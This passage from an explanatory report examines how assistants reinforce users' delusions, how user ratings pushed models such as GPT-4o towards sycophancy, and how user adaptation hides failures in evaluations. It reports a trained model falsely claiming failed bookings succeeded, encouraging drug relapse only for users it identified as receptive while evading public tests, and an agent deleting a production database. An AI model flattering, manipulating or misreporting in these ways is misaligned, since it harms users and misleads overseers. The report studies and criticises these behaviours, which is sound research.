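The assistant's influence on its own later messages was clearly the largest of the four. It is as strong as the assistant's influence on the user but lasts three times as long. It also draws on the assistant's messages, which were delusional more often than the user's. If an average assistant in these logs has endorsed a delusion in every recent message, the accumulated influence is 1.25 / (e^0.27 − 1), or about 4.0. Added to a starting level of −2.57, this gives an 81% chance that its next message is delusional too, even if the user has stopped writing anything delusional. With no recent influence, the chance would be 7%.

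This is probably the same process that carried Ines's wrong exchange rate from one table to the next. According to Mehta and colleagues, people set off sharp increases in delusional content and assistants keep it going. Consistency is usually good in an assistant, and some developers work to increase it, but here it also preserves the error.

By the same calculation, an average user who has written only delusional messages for a while would have about a 50% chance of writing another if the assistant has not endorsed the delusion, and about a 72% chance if it has endorsed it every time. These percentages assume that the fitted relationships are causal, and the logs are not enough to show this.

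When a user starts a new conversation, the assistant's earlier messages are no longer in the context, so they cannot sustain the delusion directly. Mehta and colleagues did not test this effect. Their model assumes it by resetting all influence to zero at the start of each conversation. This is plainly unrealistic for the user, who still holds the belief and whose first message about it can have the strongest of the immediate effects in the table.

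Stored memories can also carry the user's views into the new session and make the assistant more likely to agree with them. Some users in the Stanford logs deliberately recreated the old conversation. One asked the assistant for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into several new conversations and kept refining it. A new conversation is therefore a better check for a user who is unsure about an answer than for one who is attached to the old conversation and has a reason to recreate it.

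Newer models may also behave differently. In *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) tested how conversation history affects several models' replies to a user who believes that reality is a computer simulation. They tested each model at the start of the conversation, after 50 turns and after all 116. According to 404 Media, GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest, while the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better. Most of the Stanford logs with a known model come from GPT-4o, so the 81% figure could be too high for the assistants people use now.

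### Whether the assistants caused the delusions

Mehta and colleagues' main evidence for a two-way loop is that their full model fits the data better than a one-way model, which keeps the other three pathways but removes the assistant's influence on the user. The log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the data, was −128,698.67 for the full model and −130,192.91 for the one-way model. Twice the difference is 2,988, far too large to be due to chance given the full model's three extra parameters.

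The test is statistically significant partly because there are so many messages, and the improvement in log-likelihood is about 1%. More importantly, the test shows only that the assistant's messages help predict the user's next one, beyond what the user's own earlier messages predict. Economists call this Granger causality. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker than ordinary causality, because something else could influence both the user's and the assistant's messages.

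The labels themselves could produce such a result. People agreed with only 67% of the labelling model's decisions to mark a user's message as delusional, and Mehta and colleagues' model does not account for labelling errors. Suppose the labelling model misses a delusional message but correctly labels the assistant's reply, which mirrors it. The reply's label then contains information about the user's state that the user's own label lacks, so it would help to predict the user's next message even if the user had not read the reply. The subject of the conversation could have a similar effect, since both sides may keep writing about the same theory for reasons that yes-or-no labels do not capture.

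Human judges also found the task difficult. Their agreement was 0.53 on the users' messages and 0.60 on the assistants', where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Some conversations began as fiction or role-play and gradually turned serious, and it is hard to say at which message the user started to mean it.

The sample is also a problem. Many of the 19 people came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that an assistant has harmed them, and others came through journalists. Moore and colleagues also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. This makes sense for a description of delusional conversations, but it leaves no comparison group of people who talked to the same assistants as intensively and stayed well. Without one, nobody can tell which features of the conversations are specific to people who develop delusions.

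### The view that the delusions would have developed anyway

Some psychiatrists and psychologists doubt that the assistant's replies make much difference. People with delusions have long built the technology of their time into them. A paper from 1919 describes patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Later patients have worried about radios, satellites and implanted chips, but people don't conclude from this that radio causes psychosis. On this view, an assistant supplies the content of a delusion that the person would have developed anyway. A more sceptical assistant might not have helped, since contradicting a delusion often fails.

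Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, says in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that earlier technologies did not respond to what people told them. A radio cannot build on a listener's theory. This difference is real, but it shows only that an assistant could make a delusion worse.

Heavy use of an assistant could also be an early symptom of psychosis or mania rather than a cause. Someone in the early stages of either may sleep less, withdraw from friends and write to an assistant for hours at night. The assistant would then be encouraging someone who was already ill.

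In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, about half from the affected people and half from relatives, friends or others who knew them. Clinicians found delusions in 102 of the accounts and signs that the assistant had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Among people who wrote about themselves, 55% mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, but only 8% mentioned a psychotic disorder. This suggests that most were not known to be psychotic beforehand, but it does not rule out an illness that was about to appear.

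The dates of the reported harms suggest that sycophancy may have contributed to them. Most of the 86 accounts that gave a start date for the harm placed it between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic (see "How users' feedback shapes the next model"), and it also gave ChatGPT memory across conversations. If assistants only supplied the content of delusions, the number of new cases should not depend on how sycophantic they were. But more people were using assistants by then, press coverage was growing, and the survey opened in August 2025, when people could easily recall that spring and summer. Morrin and colleagues treat the accounts as an early warning and draw no conclusion about causes.

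Randomised experiments can test parts of the loop in healthy people. As the section on persuasion describes, GPT-4o raised people's belief in conspiracy theories they were already unsure about, and Jiang and colleagues' assistants gave way to their users. So both halves of the loop exist, at least with mild beliefs and for minutes at a time. Assistants have probably made some delusions stronger or longer-lasting, but no experiment could ethically test whether they bring on psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Companies could provide better evidence by releasing a less sycophantic model to randomly chosen users first and comparing how often signs of delusion appear among them and among other users.

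### How common such cases are

Chandra and colleagues report that by early 2026 the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases, and that news coverage had linked such cases to at least 14 deaths. These counts include only people who came forward or whom reporters found, without a matching count of unharmed users.

Medical records make it easier to estimate how common such cases are. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions about AI and searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there. *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026) reports that such cases were rare overall. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that they were most common among people having their first episode of psychosis, who made up 61% of the cases.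 Proponents of the loop would expect this if assistants trigger psychosis in vulnerable people. Critics would expect it too, because new delusions form during a first episode, and the people who develop them now often use an assistant. The search could also find only cases in which a clinician recorded an assistant's involvement.

OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, a figure cited in *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026). Of the 900 million weekly users the company reported in early 2026, that would be about 630,000 people. Some of them would show the same signs even if they had never used an assistant, and the estimate does not measure how many.

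## How users' feedback shapes the next model

The feedback loops in the delusional chat logs operated through the text of the conversation, while the model's weights stayed fixed. Users' reactions can also change the weights, though more slowly, from one release to the next. Those changes affect everyone who uses the new version, including people who never rated an answer.

Suppose Ines gives a thumbs-up to an answer that praises her plan to rent a warehouse. The company behind the assistant collects such ratings from many users, along with their choices between pairs of answers and records of how much they use the product. It can use these signals to train the next model or to decide whether to release a candidate model. As users get used to the new model, they may come to expect answers like the ones it gives, and their new ratings go into the next round.

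OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. It starts with a model that has learned to predict text (pre-training) and trains it on examples of ideal answers (supervised fine-tuning). In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to sample requests, and several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the simplest case, the total score is a weighted sum:

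reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

where each r is the score from one signal and each w is the weight that the company gives it. People cannot rate every practice answer, so companies often train a separate preference model to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its predictions as a reward signal.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but according to OpenAI's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model's responses flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

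A new signal can have this effect even if the old one still works. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and user ratings 0.1, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.72. If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 0.76 to 0.71. The preference reverses when user ratings have a weight of 0.2, so a modest change to the weights can alter which kind of answer training encourages. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's accounts do not give the real weights.

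Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new model seemed to like it. Some of the experts who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' positive response and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

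OpenAI had therefore used user approval twice, as a training signal and as a reason to release the model. If training has pushed a model towards answers that get a thumbs-up, a trial that counts thumbs-up will probably favour it, whether or not its answers are better. OpenAI gave less weight to the experts' impressions, although these were more independent of the ratings.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second account, on 2 May, blamed the combination of changes and described the user ratings as "likely amplifying" the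 shift. Neither account reports a test that removed one change at a time, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback, and said it would announce even subtle updates.

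### How people rate answers that take their side

OpenAI's A/B test could show that people liked the new model, but not whether its answers were good for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both how people rated sycophantic answers and how those answers affected them. They first tested 11 models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When Reddit readers had agreed that the person describing a conflict was in the wrong, the models still took that person's side in 51% of cases.

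The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict adapted from one of these Reddit posts and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one.

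| Outcome | Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | Imagined conflict, varying its supposed source | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the answer's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Intention to ask the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

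Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had received a critical answer, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. A warmer or more machine-like tone made no significant difference to how much the answer influenced their judgement. Telling participants that the answer came from a person also made no significant difference to its influence, although they rated answers more highly when they believed a person had written them.

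Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Many probably gave the answers high ratings because they thought the answers were accurate, rather than knowingly rewarding flattery. Asking users to rate answers more carefully might therefore make little difference. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to serve users' well-being, warns that models trained on such ratings are likely to learn to treat emotional support and agreement as the same thing.

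The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore cannot show whether sycophancy raised the ratings or criticism lowered them. This matters less for training, because a reward signal favours whichever answer scores higher. More importantly, participants gave their ratings straight after a single exchange, and some might have rated the answer differently a month later, once they knew how the conflict had turned out. No outsider judged the participants' own conflicts, so some of those who felt more in the right may have been right. Cheng and colleagues also did not train a model on the ratings, so they showed that the incentive exists but not how strongly it affects a real product.

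### Ratings of harmful conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined ratings that people gave in ordinary use. The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", in which the assistant could distort a user's beliefs, or the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to it. In 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025, the most common severe form was the potential to distort beliefs, found in 0.076%.

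The researchers studied ratings in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Among these, conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms got a thumbs-up more often than average. The pattern held across subjects, so a tendency to rate conversations about relationships more generously than those about software does not fully explain it.

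Some transcripts also contained signs that the harm had happened. Approval was still above average when users had adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average when they had taken actions or accepted moral judgements that did not fit their own values, often because they already regretted it. For example, some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then come back to write things like "it wasn't me". Users may give a low rating once they notice the harm, but they have no reason to while they still hold the false belief.

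These are observational data. People choose whether to rate a conversation, each rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Claude also did the classifying, so some labels will be wrong.

However, companies do not have to train on raw thumbs-up ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 requests designed to invite disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and let the preference model pick the best from samples of increasing size. If it favoured disempowering answers, their share of its picks should have risen as the samples grew, but the share hardly changed in either direction. This preference model did not share the bias in the raw ratings, but it did not select against disempowering answers either.

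The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during the year, especially from about June 2025. Users may have come to expect more personal guidance from the assistant. The rise could also reflect a change in who chose to leave ratings, or fewer reports of simple failures as the models got better at ordinary tasks. Of all the steps in the slow loop, the effect of a new model on users' expectations has the least evidence.

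### Rewarding a system by preferences it can change

Most training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. If an assistant can change them, a high rating may mean that it served the user well or that it made the user easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, formalised the problem by letting the reward function R depend on the person's state of mind, θ:

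total reward = R_θ₀(a₀) + R_θ₁(a₁) + … + R_θ(H−1)(a(H−1))

Here a is the system's action at each step, H is the number of steps the system takes into account, and each action can change the next θ.

In their example, Bob can be in one of two states, natural or influenced. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories, which puts or keeps him in the influenced state, or do nothing, which leaves him in his natural state or returns him to it. In his natural state, Bob scores being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once influenced, he scores it at +100. If the system shows them at every step, the first costs 100 and each later one earns 100:

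total = −100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2)

Doing nothing scores 0, so influencing Bob is worse than doing nothing over one step, equal over two, and better over three or more, even though Bob would have objected at the start. This result changes if a fixed version of Bob judges every step.

| Whose preferences count | Total for influencing Bob at every step | Total for doing nothing | Better choice |
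|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | 100(H − 2) | 0 | Influence him if H is above 2 |
| Bob's at the start | −100H | 0 | Do nothing |
| Bob's at the end | +100H | 0 | Influence him, even if H is 1 |

Always using Bob's initial preferences can keep him from changing. If he began as a conspiracy theorist, the system would act to keep him one even if he later changed his mind. Optimizing only one step ahead removes the incentive in Bob's case but creates others. For instance, it rewards clickbait, which wins clicks immediately but loses the user's trust later. Only optimizing over a longer period creates an incentive to avoid it.

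Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences count. All of them either allowed some unwanted influence or ruled out so much that the system might be of little use. The strictest accepts a plan only if every possible version of the person would consider it at least as good as doing nothing, which in Bob's case leaves only doing nothing. Mathematics alone cannot distinguish unwanted influence from welcome influence, because the same numbers could describe either. For example, if the system had introduced Bob to music he disliked at first and came to love, most people would want it to continue.

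According to Carroll and colleagues, standard training on human preferences resembles judging an answer by the preferences a person has after reading it, because that is when people give their ratings. An answer can then earn a high rating by persuading or flattering the rater, even if the model doesn't plan ahead. If flattered users come to expect flattery and mark down answers without it, each round of training could strengthen the model's tendency to flatter. Nobody seems to have tested this with real users over several releases.

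### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an older experiment that shows how far such training can go when the ratings are easy to exploit. In each round, Llama 3 8B, a small model even then, talked with simulated users who approved or disapproved of its answers, and the researchers trained it on those ratings.

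In one task, the model had to book tickets with a tool that always failed, and users could not see the failure. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to report that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip was not a good idea. In another task, users described urges such as returning to drugs and approved of answers that encouraged those urges. The model had begun with safety training that discouraged such answers, but it was giving them within a few rounds.

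The researchers then changed the second task so that only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from what they revealed about themselves, and gave harmful encouragement only to them and appropriate advice to everyone else. A company that looked at average behaviour could easily miss this. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after training on these ratings.

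The simulated users were other language models told what to like, and Williams and colleagues deliberately chose situations where they expected trouble. The experiment therefore shows what training on bad ratings can do, but not how often real ratings are this bad.

Later research has questioned how much sycophancy comes from preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through every saved stage of models whose developers published the whole training process, and finds that it arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. If so, removing users' ratings would leave much of the sycophancy, and developers' choice of example answers would be more to blame. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites conflicting results on whether models are sycophantic after pre-training alone, and evidence that preference datasets reward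 answers that protect the user's self-image.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), training models to be warmer raised their error rates by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and 11 points when the user stated a belief. A company could also make a model less reliable, then, by choosing a friendlier tone, without using any user ratings.

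These findings are compatible with OpenAI's account, because a model can acquire most of its sycophancy early in training and a change in the reward signals can still increase it noticeably. The published training processes also use prepared comparisons between answers, which may reward different things than thumbs-up ratings from people asking for advice about their own lives.

### Information that only users have

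Without users' ratings, developers would lose information that no benchmark contains. A test can check a VAT calculation, but only Ines knows whether the table fitted her ledger or whether the supplier accepted the terms in her letter. In OpenAI's experience, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company also learned from ordinary use how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. OpenAI's own tests missed the problem with the April update, and user feedback was among the signals that alerted the company within days.

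Ratings are probably most informative when users can check the result, as with software. The simulated users in the booking task could not see that the tool had failed, and people who ask whether they were right in an argument may hear only their own side. A company could give more weight to ratings on tasks where users can check the result, though it would have to identify those tasks reliably.

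It would also have to account for missing feedback. Many failures draw no reaction (see "Whether users' adaptation hides model failures in evaluations"). *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed sycophancy and then limited the assistant to practical tasks. If people who dislike flattery stop asking for advice, the average approval of flattering answers can rise through survivorship bias, even though nobody has changed their mind.

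### Safeguards and the evidence for them

After the April update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. One way to do this is to ask people to rate advice weeks later, when they know more about its consequences. The Claude ratings suggest that this would help with messages people come to regret, but less with false beliefs, because users who had adopted them still approved of the conversation. In Bob's case, waiting until the end would make matters worse, since by then he approves of having been influenced. Delayed ratings would also miss people who had stopped using the assistant. No published experiment seems to have compared training the same model on immediate ratings with training it on delayed ones.

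Some of OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that the A/B test missed, which counts in favour of expert review. But one case cannot show how reliable such impressions are. Judging that would also require knowing how often testers feel uneasy about models that turn out to be fine, and how often they miss a harmful one.

Cheng and colleagues propose that regulators require companies to test for sycophancy before release. Such a test might have caught the April update, which flattered users in general, but it is less likely to catch behaviour that only a few users see. In the experiments with simulated users, the harmful models often scored about the same on public sycophancy tests as before training, with no difference when only 2% of users rewarded harm. Single-question tests can also miss sycophancy that grows within a conversation (see "How the assistant's answers change with conversation length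 and memory"). Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting a model's answers to the kinds of conversation it had in training, which only the company can do.

They also tried two safeguards during training. Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce harmful encouragement, even when it made up 75% of the training data. But it improved the models' scores on the public tests, so a company relying on those scores would have underestimated the problem. The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the ticket and more often talked the user out of the trip, which is harder to detect.

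Newer models have done better than GPT-4o in some tests, including the simulated-reality test described earlier. But companies change many things between releases, so these results do not show which safeguard helped. A company could find out more by training two versions of a model that differ only in their use of ratings, giving each version to a randomly chosen group of users, and asking both groups several weeks later what they had done with the advice.

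## Whether users' adaptation hides model failures in evaluations

Comparing two versions of a model by their users' reactions works only if the users are comparable. Ines's provider kept the model's weights the same from January to June. Over those months she learned to name her columns, gave up on freight forecasts and stopped recalculating the VAT. She had fewer failures to complain about as a result, and noticed fewer of those that remained. A provider that judged the model by her complaints would conclude that it had improved.

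### What goes into a success rate

Measured success is the joint product of the model, the prompts people write, the tasks they bring and the failures they report:

measured success = 1 − Σ_k w_k × f_k(M, P) × r_k

Here k is a kind of task, w_k is its share of all requests, f_k(M, P) is how often model M fails at it with prompts P, and r_k is the share of those failures that users report. Evaluators usually want to know about M, but w, P and r can all change while M stays the same.

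Suppose Ines asks the assistant for 60 tables and 40 freight forecasts in January. It fails on 20% of the tables and 50% of the forecasts, and she reports 80% of the failures. By May, better prompts have halved the failures on tables, and she asks for letters instead of forecasts. The assistant fails on 5% of the letters, and she now reports only 25% of all failures. The table adds these changes one at a time.

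| Change | Actual failures per 100 requests | Reported failures | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 32 | 25.6 | 74.4% |
| Better prompts for tables | 26 | 20.8 | 79.2% |
| Letters instead of forecasts | 8 | 6.4 | 93.6% |
| Fewer failures reported | 8 | 2 | 98.0% |

Ines is better off with 8 failures than with 32. But a newcomer who brought her January prompts and tasks to the same model would still get 32, so her improvement isn't evidence that the model got better. The drop in reporting is worse because it makes the success rate inaccurate even for Ines.

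When people quit, averages over the remaining users are also subject to survivorship bias. Each way of hiding failures needs its own test.

| What users do | What the records miss | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Write better prompts | Failures that a newcomer's prompts would cause | Run old and new prompts on both models |
| Avoid some tasks | Failures on tasks that nobody brings any more | Use a fixed set of tasks |
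| Leave errors unreported | Failures that still affect the user | Have someone else check a random sample of answers |
| Quit | Failures that drove people away | Follow everyone who started |

### Better prompts and avoided tasks

In the DALL-E experiment, adapted prompts accounted for nearly half of the newer model's gain in the copying task. The most useful part of such a test for finding hidden failures is running newcomers' prompts on the current model, because those prompts expose problems that experienced users have learned to work around.

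Rerunning users' old messages on a new model is harder with long conversations. A user's second message responds to the old model's first answer and may make no sense after a different answer. Evaluators can rerun opening requests, but to test later turns they need people to have the conversation again.

Logs also cannot show how a model would handle requests that users have stopped making, and Copilot users did narrow their range of tasks. A fixed set of tasks solves this problem only if it dates from before users learned what to avoid. If Ines's provider built its test from last month's conversations, the test would contain no freight forecasts.

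METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people used different models on the same task. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, randomly assigned people to an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, or a newer one, Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not switch to a task that suited their model better, but they could adapt their prompts, so the 1.8 includes the effect of whatever they learned along the way. Because the pilot used only one task, it also cannot show how much the newer model would help with others.

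### When users check less

Suppose that a provider improves its assistant so that errors fall from 10% of answers to 6%. Over the same period, users go from checking 60% of answers to checking 20%. They catch every error in the answers they check, and errors are equally common in the rest. With e errors per 100 answers and a share c of answers checked,

errors found = e × c

errors missed = e × (1 − c)

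| Per 100 answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10 | 6 |
| Answers checked | 60 | 20 |
| Errors found | 6 | 1.2 |
| Errors missed | 4 | 4.8 |

If users report every error they find, the provider sees reported errors fall by 80%. The actual error rate has fallen by 40%, and users miss 20% more errors than they did at the start. At this level of checking, the error rate would have to drop below 5% before users missed fewer errors than they did at the start.

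The result changes if people learn which answers to check. If the riskiest fifth of the answers contained three of the six errors, users who checked that fifth would miss only three. The auto-approval figures for Claude Code cannot show whether experienced users have learned to check selectively.

To measure how many errors get past users, someone else can check a random sample of answers, including ones that drew no complaint, against the ledger, the original source or a test. With 1,000 answers from each period, the checker could very probably tell an error rate of 10% from one of 6%. Comparing the errors found this way with the ones users reported also gives the reporting rate, r, for each kind of task.

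A user's acceptance cannot replace such a check, even when the user is an expert. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions with and without a language model. Physicians who had been right on their own kept their answer about 65% of the time when the model was wrong. This rose to 92% when they judged that none of the model's cited sources supported its answer, and fell to 35% when they judged that at least one did. The researchers did not assign the citations at random, so some of this difference may come from the kinds of error involved. Still, a checker who relies on the assistant's own citations could easily miss the same errors.

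### How many failures draw a reaction

An invisible failure is one that the user does not overtly react to. To find out how common these are, Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analysed 100,000 English WildChat conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from between April 2023 and May 2024. Their method identified some kind of failure in 63% of the conversations. Of the failed conversations, 79% contained only invisible failures and 12% only visible ones, where the user complained, corrected the assistant or repeated the request. In the other 9%, the user reacted to some problems but not to others.

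Users may notice failures that don't show in the transcript. The most common pattern was what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, in which the conversation stops with the request unresolved. The user may have recognised a bad answer and given up. In another common pattern, the confidence trap, the assistant states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it. A company that counts complaints misses both patterns, but only the confidence trap leaves the user with a false belief.

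The 79% also includes many conversations that could not contain a reaction to the answer, because in 63% of the conversations the user sent only one message. Among conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were invisible, which is the better estimate of how often people stay silent about a failure when they continue the conversation.

Complaints are also a biased sample of failures. Among the ten most common subjects, visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often see that a program does not work. In creative writing, the typical problem was a plausible answer to something the user had not quite asked for. A company that set its priorities by complaints would focus too much on code and too little on subjects where mistakes are harder to see.

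Potts and Sudhof worked out the categories by reading transcripts themselves, then had Claude Opus 4.6 label the full set. On a sample of 10,000, it agreed with GPT-5.4 about the type of failure 94% of the time. But both models were using the same summary of signals, such as "user corrects AI", which they and a third model had extracted beforehand. When they worked from the transcripts instead, agreement fell to 86%. They also often disagreed about the signals. Corrected for chance, their agreement was only 0.49 out of 1 on whether an answer contained a factual error and 0.20 on whether the assistant had made a silent assumption.

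These figures compare models with each other, and two models can share a mistaken idea of what counts as a failure. The risk is greatest in conversations where the user did not react, because the models have no complaint to go by. However, the main finding would hold even with many such mistakes. If half of the invisible failures were false alarms, the other half would still make up 65% of all remaining failures.

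Potts and Sudhof also tested whether newer models have the same problem by having four of them, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer the requests from 2,000 single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but we can learn little about users from this because the people who wrote the requests never saw the new answers. Opus 4.6 was also labelling its own answers. It may be worse at finding its own mistakes than those of a much weaker model, so the true failure rate could be higher.

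Reusing old requests keeps the tasks fixed, so users can't hide failures by avoiding the tasks that cause them. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that old prompts don't reflect how users have changed since. The failure rate in current use could be well above 10% if people now bring harder work to assistants, but it could be lower for the same task if they have learned to write prompts that suit newer models. Running current requests on both the old and the new models would help separate these effects.

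Public databases of AI incidents probably miss even more, because they include a failure only if someone notices and publicises it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 incidents from two such databases. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's production database, and the founder learned of it only afterwards. In others, people had stopped supervising an agent while it still performed as expected, which is how errors go unnoticed in the worked example. One database had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both.

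### Developers who did not want to work without AI

Users' adaptation can also hide a model's benefits. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains how this probably happened in a METR study of open-source developers. From August 2025, METR paid 57 developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. METR compared how long tasks took with and without AI, using data from more than 800 tasks.

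By then, many developers were used to working with coding agents. Between 30% and 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take AI two hours but would take the developer 20. METR also had more trouble recruiting, because more developers did not want to do half of their work without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

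Random assignment could not correct for this, because developers had chosen which tasks to submit before METR assigned them. The comparison was fair for the submitted tasks, but many of the tasks where AI would have helped most were probably missing. The 30% to 50% figure is a share of developers, not tasks, so nobody knows how much work they held back.

In METR's earlier study, which used AI tools from the first half of 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the new study, tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who took part in both studies (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less time for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much AI's effect has grown since the earlier study.

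METR's explanation depends on developers being able to predict where AI helps, and METR warns that developers' estimates can be quite unreliable. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, gives the explanation some support. AI reduced task time by 12% where developers had expected it to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the other tasks. This evidence is weak because TFD gives no margins of error and chose the one-hour threshold partly for the larger difference it produced. TFD also estimates that the overall time saving could be 20% instead of 6% if half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data and resembled those with the largest gains.

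Some people probably stayed away because the pay was lower than the $150 an hour METR had paid in the earlier study, rather than out of attachment to AI. Time was also harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

In a separate analysis, METR (2026) used a language model to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, for each task in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff. By these estimates, AI made the work about 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The transcripts can include the kind of work that developers withheld from the experiment, but they leave out work people prefer not to give to an agent. Because people chose which tasks were included in each case, this method may overstate the average benefit, while the experiment probably understated it.

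The closest available evidence on missing users comes from the developers who refused to take part, although they refused because they valued AI. No published study seems to have followed people who quit an assistant because it worked badly for them. In the earlier invented example, 100 people signed up, and the 60 who stayed succeeded in 75% of their conversations. If nothing is known about the other 40, the average success rate for everyone who started could be from 45% to 85%. A company could narrow this range by asking people who left what went wrong and having someone independently check the last answers they received.

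### Testing the model without users

Testing a model on its own removes the effects of users' adaptation, but it can greatly overstate what people achieve with the model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial of medical advice by Bean and others with 1,298 members of the public. The models identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios when the researchers tested them alone, but people using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

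A gap of 60 points could arise because users leave out an important symptom, because the model fails to ask about it, or because users get the right answer and do not act on it. The two percentages do not show which of these matters most, or how people would do after months of practice. The gap could be smaller for experienced users.

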